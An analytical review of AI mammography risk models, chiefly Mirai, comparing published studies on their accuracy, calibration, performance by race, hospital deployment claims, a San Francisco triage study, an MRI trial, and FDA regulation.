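In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026) tested two detection models and two risk models on 20,187 Swedish examinations, all from Hologic machines, and reported each model's results by name. The table gives AUCs for three tasks. The first is finding any cancer diagnosed before the next screen, including those the radiologists found. The second covers only interval cancers. The third covers cancers diagnosed after at least one further screening round, up to seven years later. The last column gives the share of interval cancers each model flags when it also flags 10% of the women without one.

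| Model | Built for | Any cancer | Interval cancers | Later cancers | Interval cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara Risk | Risk | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 49.8% |
| Transpara Detection | Detection | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 41.0% |
| RSNA Detection | Detection | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 36.9% |
| Mirai | Risk | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 34.1% |

Transpara Risk, a research version of a commercial product, outperformed Mirai on every task. Its makers trained it only on mammograms that radiologists had read as negative, whereas Mirai's training set included mammograms with visible tumours. Wang and colleagues suggest that such tumours may make a network rely less on subtler patterns in the tissue. Mirai did no better than Transpara Detection on interval or later cancers, although only Mirai was designed for prediction. Mirai still clearly outperformed breast density, which many hospitals use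 to choose women for extra scans. Density alone had an AUC of 0.64 for interval cancers and flagged 19.8% of them.

Another competing model predicts risk over ten years. DenseBreast-info's *Can AI Predict Breast Cancer Risk 10 Years in Advance?* reports that Eriksson and colleagues developed and tested it on three groups totalling 17,913 people. AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts 10-year breast cancer risk* gives AUCs of 0.70 to 0.72 for the new model and 0.63 to 0.64 for Mirai. In one Swedish group, the 10% of women with the highest scores had 33% of the cancers under the new model, 24% under Mirai and 23% under Tyrer-Cuzick. Some disadvantage for Mirai is to be expected, because its developers designed it to predict risk over five years and its competitors ran this test, but its lead over Tyrer-Cuzick had almost disappeared.

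### Calibration

Few researchers check whether a model's percentages are right. Only six of the 41 studies in the 2026 review reported calibration.

Mirai overestimated risk at Kaiser. Arasu and colleagues grouped the women by BCSC risk and found ratios of observed to expected cancers (O/E) between 0.49 and 0.76 for Mirai, compared with 1.02 to 1.08 for the BCSC model. They attribute the difference to Mirai having learned to predict existing and future cancers together, whereas the Kaiser women had just had a negative mammogram. That is plausible, but it probably doesn't explain the whole error. If about a quarter of the cancers Mirai learned from were already present, as in the Boston test set, removing them would lower a perfect ratio of 1 to about 0.75, which is close to the highest Kaiser ratio but well above the lowest.

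*Performance of clinical breast cancer risk prediction models* (2026) reports a better result from the Mayo Clinic. Kaul and colleagues followed 12,308 women, 250 of whom developed breast cancer within five years, and compared Mirai with three clinical models.

| Model | O/E, all breast cancers (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Mirai | 0.96 (0.85–1.08) |
| Tyrer-Cuzick, with measured density and a genetic score | 0.99 (0.87–1.13) |
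| Gail | 1.22 (1.07–1.38) |
| BCSC | 1.38 (1.22–1.56) |

Mirai predicted close to the right total number of cancers, but it overestimated risk for roughly the half of women at lowest risk. A programme using it to screen low-risk women less often would therefore identify too few of them. Mirai also ranked women by risk well, with a C-index of 0.71, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for the clinical models.

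Kaul and colleagues also report that Mirai overestimated the risk of invasive cancer, with an observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) of 0.68. This is almost entirely because Mirai predicts the risk of all breast cancers, including those still confined to the milk ducts (in situ), and only 176 of the 250 cancers were invasive. The O/E of 0.96 for all breast cancers means that Mirai predicted about 260, and 176 divided by 260 is 0.68. A doctor who reads Mirai's figure as a risk of invasive cancer would tend to overestimate that risk.

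The Mexican study reports an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 0.99, but this overstates how well Mirai was calibrated. The researchers excluded women without five years of follow-up. Women with cancer are less likely than healthy women to disappear from a hospital's records, so the observed cancer rate is probably too high. Seven of the 76 cancers also appeared after the five years that Mirai covers, and without them the ratio would be about 0.90.

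These studies give no single correction that a hospital could apply to Mirai's scores. To use a percentage cut-off, a hospital would first have to compare the scores with its own cancer records.

### Results by race

The first sizeable outside test of Mirai on Black women came from Chicago. *Independent evaluation and validation of mammography-based breast cancer risk models*, a 2022 conference abstract, reported on 829 examinations of African American women that preceded a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21 in the developers' Boston test. The five-year AUC was 0.66 for African American women and 0.64 for white women, with narrow and heavily overlapping confidence intervals. The one-year AUCs were far apart, at 0.78 for African American women and 0.63 for white women. According to Allegretto, in *AI model uses diverse data to predict breast cancer*, the full paper a year later found no evidence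 that accuracy differed by race.

The one-year gap in the abstract is weak evidence that Mirai predicts risk better for Black women than for white women, because the groups may have differed in how many tumours were already visible. The five-year figures are good evidence that Mirai ranked Black women in Chicago by risk about as well as white women, though not very accurately for either group. *Evaluation of Mirai on ChiMEC high-risk cohort* (2023) notes that the researchers did not assess calibration, so Mirai's percentages could be too high or too low for Black women.

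There is less evidence on other groups. The Chicago abstract included only 20 examinations that preceded cancer in Hispanic women and 80 in Asian and Native American women. The C-index for the Asian and Native American women was 0.59, with an interval of 0.49 to 0.70. The C-index in Mexico was 0.63, close to the 0.64 for all the women in Chicago. Kaiser's data could provide more evidence, since they include 861 cancers in Asian or Pacific Islander women, 561 in Hispanic women and 327 in Black women, but Arasu and colleagues did not break down Mirai's accuracy by race.

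### Early tumours or long-term risk

A high Mirai score could mean that the image shows early signs of a tumour, too faint for a radiologist to act on, or that the woman's tissue makes her more likely to develop cancer at some point. A woman who may already have a tumour needs an MRI soon, while a woman with long-term susceptibility might benefit from years of closer screening or from preventive drugs.

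Omoleye and colleagues replaced the images of the breast that developed cancer with mirror images of the woman's healthy breast, then ran Mirai again. Allegretto reports that the one-year AUC fell to 0.51, no better than guessing, and the five-year AUC to 0.56. When the group instead replaced the images of the healthy breast with mirror images of the affected one, accuracy did not change. Age, inherited risk and overall density affect both breasts, so if Mirai relied mainly on them, images of the healthy breast should have predicted cancer nearly as well.

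Copying a breast image makes the two sides identical. *AsymMirai* (2024) found that Mirai relies on differences between the breasts and rates such mirrored examinations as low-risk, even when they contain a lesion that needs follow-up. Some of the drop in Chicago may therefore be a side effect of the copying, but this is unlikely to explain all of it, because the reverse swap also made the breasts identical and did not worsen the ranking.

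In an English study, *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting*, Santeramo, Damiani and colleagues (2024) matched each of 1,693 women whose cancer was found at screening to a healthy woman of the same age, screened at the same site on the same type of Hologic machine. Every woman also had a mammogram from three years earlier. Mirai had the highest AUC of four algorithms on both sets of images, although the other three were built for detection. On the earlier images, its AUC was 0.74 for women whose tumours measured at least 30 mm when found, and 0.64 for those with tumours under 10 mm. Large tumours are more likely to have been present three years earlier, so this difference would be expected if Mirai detects early tumours.

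The results for small tumours also partly support the other reading. Many of these tumours had probably not formed three years earlier, yet Mirai still scored 0.64, while the detection algorithms scored between 0.54 and 0.56. Santeramo and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms might be responding to a change throughout the breast instead of a spot where cancer is starting. They could not check whether the tumour later appeared in the suspicious area. At Kaiser, Mirai's AUC was still 0.67 after the group excluded all cancers from the first year, a result that missed tumours alone cannot easily explain.

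In *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut mammograms from New York University's hospitals into small squares, ran each through Mirai's image encoder and grouped similar squares based on the results. They then fitted a simple statistical model to find which groups were associated with cancer within five years. Patches of dense tissue and scattered specks of calcium raised the predicted risk, as did markers stuck to the skin and the metal clips that doctors leave in the breast after a biopsy. A clip indicates that a doctor once found something worth testing, which is a known risk factor. Squares in the higher-risk groups were also more common in dense breasts and came from women about three years older on average.

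These patterns look more like signs of long-term risk than of tumours. But the New York group replaced the rest of Mirai with its own statistical model, so its results show what information the encoder extracts but not how much Mirai relies on it. The Chicago experiment is stronger evidence because it tested the complete model. Most of Mirai's accuracy in the first year or two probably comes from tumours that are already growing. At four or five years the AUC is lower, and the remaining accuracy probably comes from a mixture of slow-growing tumours and ordinary risk factors, such as age and density, that Mirai can detect in the image.

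## Use of Mirai in hospitals, claimed and tested

Yala and colleagues introduced Mirai in January 2021 and called for prospective trials of how such models affect patients' care "before widespread adoption". MIT has since reported growing numbers of hospitals, most recently 136 in 33 countries, but the best evidence from new patients comes from a single study at one hospital.

Publicity about Mirai tends not to distinguish between downloading the model, validating it, studying it in new patients and using it in routine care. Anyone can download Mirai. A hospital validates it by running it on stored mammograms and comparing the scores with known outcomes. There is little public evidence that any hospital uses the scores to guide routine care.

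### What MIT and its partners have announced

The developers released Mirai's code and the trained model under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change or sell the software. The licence does not establish that the software is fit for patients, and the developers meant the release for research and told users not to base clinical decisions on it. They also offer a packaged version that a hospital can install on its own server to get a score for each examination. A hospital can therefore have Mirai installed without any doctor seeing the scores. *‘It’s going to set the bar pretty high’*, from Community Jameel, the charity that co-founded the Jameel Clinic, describes a plan to give hospitals the code for "local validation ahead of deployment".

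Most published totals for Mirai describe its validation. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Personalizing the future of breast cancer screening* gives the latest of these totals, and the clinic's *MIRAI is redefining the future of breast cancer screening* gives an older, smaller one. The claim of "about 2 million mammograms across 21 countries" also describes validation. The closest dated figure is in Community Jameel's *Nearly 16000 women in Japan died of breast cancer this year* (2025), which reports more than two million mammograms from 72 hospitals in 23 countries.

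That announcement also shows that a hospital can join the list by running a useful test of Mirai that won't change anyone's care. It introduced a collaboration with Japan's National Cancer Center Hospital, where, according to TechBullion, researchers will run Mirai on mammograms from 2013 to 2024 and compare its scores with what happened to the women.

Some announcements claim more than their details support. Zawya's *Jameel Clinic at MIT and KFSH&RC launch pioneering AI early breast cancer* announces a launch at a Saudi hospital, but adds that the tools are still "undergoing a number of tests". It also repeats, almost word for word, a 2021 sentence saying that the team was "actively working on" bringing Mirai into care at Massachusetts General.

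| Date | Statement | Source | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | "Installed" at Massachusetts General | MIT | Software in place, clinical use in preparation |
| July 2023 or later | "Launch" in Saudi Arabia | Zawya | Testing |
| Undated | 43 or 44 hospitals, 14 countries, over 1.9 million mammograms | MIT Jameel Clinic | Validation |
| November 2025 | 72 hospitals, 23 countries, over 2 million mammograms | Community Jameel | Validation |
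| Undated | 115 hospitals, 29 countries, over 2.7 million mammograms | MIT Jameel Clinic | Validation |
| Undated, latest | 136 hospitals, 33 countries, 3.2 million mammograms | MIT Jameel Clinic | Validation |
| Undated | Apollo Hospitals in India has a protocol for using Mirai on patients | MIT Jameel Clinic | Preparation for routine care, possibly its start |
| Undated | Chile is planning clinical use and studying cost-effectiveness | MIT Jameel Clinic | Planning |

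Mirai's use at Apollo comes closest to routine care, but MIT's page gives no patient numbers or results for it. The developers' seven-hospital study covered 128,793 examinations, about 4% of MIT's 3.2 million if that figure counts examinations. Independent studies have added several hundred thousand more. MIT's totals don't show how well Mirai's scores matched outcomes in the rest.

### The San Francisco study

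In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested Mirai on new patients at a San Francisco safety-net hospital, where 92% of patients have public insurance or none. Yala, who helped develop Mirai, is a co-author, so the study is not independent.

At this hospital, as at many others, a woman normally goes home before a radiologist reads her mammogram. If it looks abnormal, she has to come back for more imaging, and perhaps again for a biopsy. Reading every mammogram immediately would take more staff and machine time than the hospital has. Chung and colleagues wanted to know whether Mirai could be used to choose the women whose mammograms were most worth reading immediately.

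From December 2024 to June 2025, Mirai computed a one-year risk score for each of 4,145 women right after her mammogram. The group had set the cut-off on 114,229 of the hospital's older mammograms to flag the top tenth, but it flagged 525 of the women, or 12.7%. On one or two days a week, when a research coordinator was available, flagged women could have an immediate reading and, if needed, more imaging the same day. Of the 115 women flagged on those days, 100 took part and eight declined. The 410 women flagged on other days received the usual care, and neither they nor their radiologists knew about the flag.

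| Time from the mammogram to | Fast-tracked women | Flagged women with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Screening result, median | 13 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| End of diagnostic imaging, median | 1.3 hours | 35.5 days |
| Biopsy, median | 20 days | 59 days |
| Biopsy, mean, women whose screening found cancer | 9.5 days | 73.8 days |

The last row compares only six women with ten, and the hospital chose the fast-track days according to the coordinator's schedule instead of at random. Still, the women on the two sets of days were similar in age and breast density, and small differences between them could not explain a gap of 64 days.

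Reading the mammograms immediately saved the time, and would have done so for any woman, whatever her score. Mirai's contribution was choosing the women. Screening found 25 cancers in the whole study, 17 of them in women Mirai had flagged. The other eight women with cancer would have stayed in the slow queue. A random selection of the same size would have included about three of the 25.

Chung and colleagues report a cancer rate of 60 per 1,000 among the fast-tracked women, which matches the rate they had expected from the older mammograms. But that figure is based on six cancers in 100 women, with a confidence interval from 22 to 126 per 1,000. The rate among all 525 flagged women was 32 per 1,000, which is more reliable and about half the expected rate. It is still about 15 times the rate among the women Mirai did not flag.

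Radiologists read 94 of the 100 mammograms immediately, and 26 of the 31 women who needed more imaging had it the same day. The hospital needed no extra staff, and other women did not wait significantly longer. The hospital screens about 31 women on a working day, so Mirai would flag around four of them. Other hospitals may find it harder to control how many women are flagged. Chung and colleagues cite an earlier triage study in which an AI model flagged 29% of women, although the researchers had planned for 14%.

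A possible drawback of fast-tracking was extra imaging, which radiologists requested for 31% of the fast-tracked women, against 21.5% of flagged women with usual care (P = 0.04). The radiologists knew that Mirai had rated the fast-tracked women as high risk, and the women were still in the building, so it was easy to ask for another image. Six of these 31 women had cancer. A larger trial could show whether fast-tracking finds more cancers or mostly causes more false alarms.

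Chung and colleagues did not measure whether earlier biopsies led to cancers being found at an earlier stage or to longer survival, and their study was far too small to do so. They used Mirai for the task it does best, picking out women who probably already have a tumour. They did not test using a five-year score to decide who gets MRI or who can safely be screened less often.

### MRI for women with high AI scores

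The ScreenTrustMRI trial, which *The Lancet* published online on 30 November 2026, used the AI tool AISmartDensity, Hall reports. Mirai was not part of the trial. Readers may link the two because Fredrik Strand, the trial's senior author, and Kevin Smith, another of its authors, also worked on the 2021 Mirai paper.

AISmartDensity scored women whose mammograms radiologists had read as normal. Хусаинов (2026) puts their number at almost 60,000 in *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди*. The trial then compared MRI with no MRI among 1,315 women with high scores and followed them for 27 months. Its main outcome, "early detection failure", meant an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. The rate was 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it, or one fewer case for every 47 women scanned.

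That is a large benefit, but it rests on few cases, roughly 17 women against three if the two groups were about equal in size. The true reduction could therefore be well above or below fivefold. Хусаинов adds that nobody yet knows whether the extra MRI prevents deaths, and that AISmartDensity is not yet approved for routine use.

Hall also reports a comparison with DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial that gave MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. MRI reduced interval cancers by 19.4 per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustMRI and by 4.1 in DENSE. Strand and colleagues argue that AI is a better way than density to select women for MRI because it can find high-risk women at every density. They may well be right, but the trials took place in different countries and years, and neither directly compared the two methods.

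The result makes it more plausible that MRI would help women with high Mirai scores, but it does not show by how much. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, describes the selected women as having a raised risk that the mammogram had missed a cancer. Mirai's five-year score also picks out women whose cancer has yet to start, and a single MRI helps them less. The benefit would therefore depend on how many of the flagged women had a hidden tumour, which a trial would have to measure.

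### The cost of acting on scores

Fast-tracking in San Francisco mostly reordered work the hospital would have done anyway. Giving extra scans to women with normal mammograms adds work, and a national programme would need a great many of these scans.

Britain screens 2.2 million women a year. In RSNA's *AI Tool Identifies Women at High Risk of Interval Breast Cancer* (2025), Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge radiologist and co-author of the British study of Mirai and interval cancers, calculates that recalling the 20% with the highest scores would mean giving 440,000 women MRI or contrast-enhanced mammography (an X-ray taken after an injection of dye that makes many tumours easier to see). Recalling only the top 5% would reduce this to 110,000 women, but on that study's figures it would cover 14.5% of the interval cancers, compared with 42.4% for the top 20%.

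ScreenTrustMRI's 1,315 participants were about 2% of the women whose mammograms the software scored. Extending the programme to women with lower scores is likely to find fewer cancers per scan, so the study is not evidence for recalling a fifth of all women. Gilbert's group plans to model the costs of using AI to choose women for extra imaging, then test the approach in a trial. The result will depend on local prices and spare scanner time as well as the model's accuracy.

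### Regulation and commercial products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) first authorised software that predicts breast cancer risk from images on 30 May 2025. The software was Allix5, which the company Clairity sells as Clairity Breast. The FDA used its "de novo" route, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent already legally on the market, so Mirai cannot have had a clearance for this use before that date. MIT Jameel Clinic's current page on Mirai does not mention a clearance from any regulator. Mirai appears to remain research software in the United States, and the San Francisco group ran it under the approval of a university ethics board.

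Constance Lehman, one of Mirai's developers, founded Clairity in 2020, according to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*. Allix5 reads images from the same two Hologic machines that supplied Mirai's training data. But the FDA's order does not mention Mirai or describe how Allix5 works, and the authorisation of Allix5 does not extend to Mirai. The order also gives no accuracy figures, so it cannot be used to judge which of the two predicts better.

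The authorisation brings duties that nobody has for Mirai. A company selling this kind of software must show that the software's predicted risks match observed cancer rates across the range of risk, and must report results by hospital, demographic group and type of machine. After sale, it must keep checking the software's performance and tell users what it finds. A hospital that downloads Mirai would have to do all this itself, and independent tests have found Mirai's predicted risks to be anywhere from nearly exact to about double the observed rates.

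The FDA also limits such software to predicting future cancer. Under its rules, doctors should consider the output only after the radiologist has read the mammogram, and the output must not guide that reading. The San Francisco group used Mirai before the reading and told the radiologists which women it had flagged. That kind of triage would probably need a different authorisation, even for a company whose risk model is already authorised.

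In November 2026 DeepHealth announced FDA clearance for a competing product, Mammo Risk, through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026) describes it as the first cleared risk model for 3D mammography, which builds a picture of the breast in thin slices. It works with machines from several makers and estimates risk over three, four and five years. More than 90% of American mammography centres now have 3D equipment, but Mirai reads only the four standard 2D images. A billing code for this kind of risk assessment takes effect in January 2027, but it is for tracking use and does not guarantee that insurers will pay.

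Both MIT and Clairity have linked their models to the 2026 NCCN guidelines. Levy, in *A New Standard for Breast Cancer Screening*, an article on the Jameel Clinic's website, calls Mirai "the core technology that brought about this change" and writes that the guidelines recommend MRI for women whose AI score is high enough. But according to DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI screening tools comparative tables*, the guidelines only let such women "consider" MRI, and they accept a Gail score as well as an AI one. Clairity (2026) presented the same update as an endorsement of AI risk scores and said its own model was the first with FDA authorisation. Research on Mirai may well have influenced the guidelines, but Levy quotes no passage from them that names Mirai.
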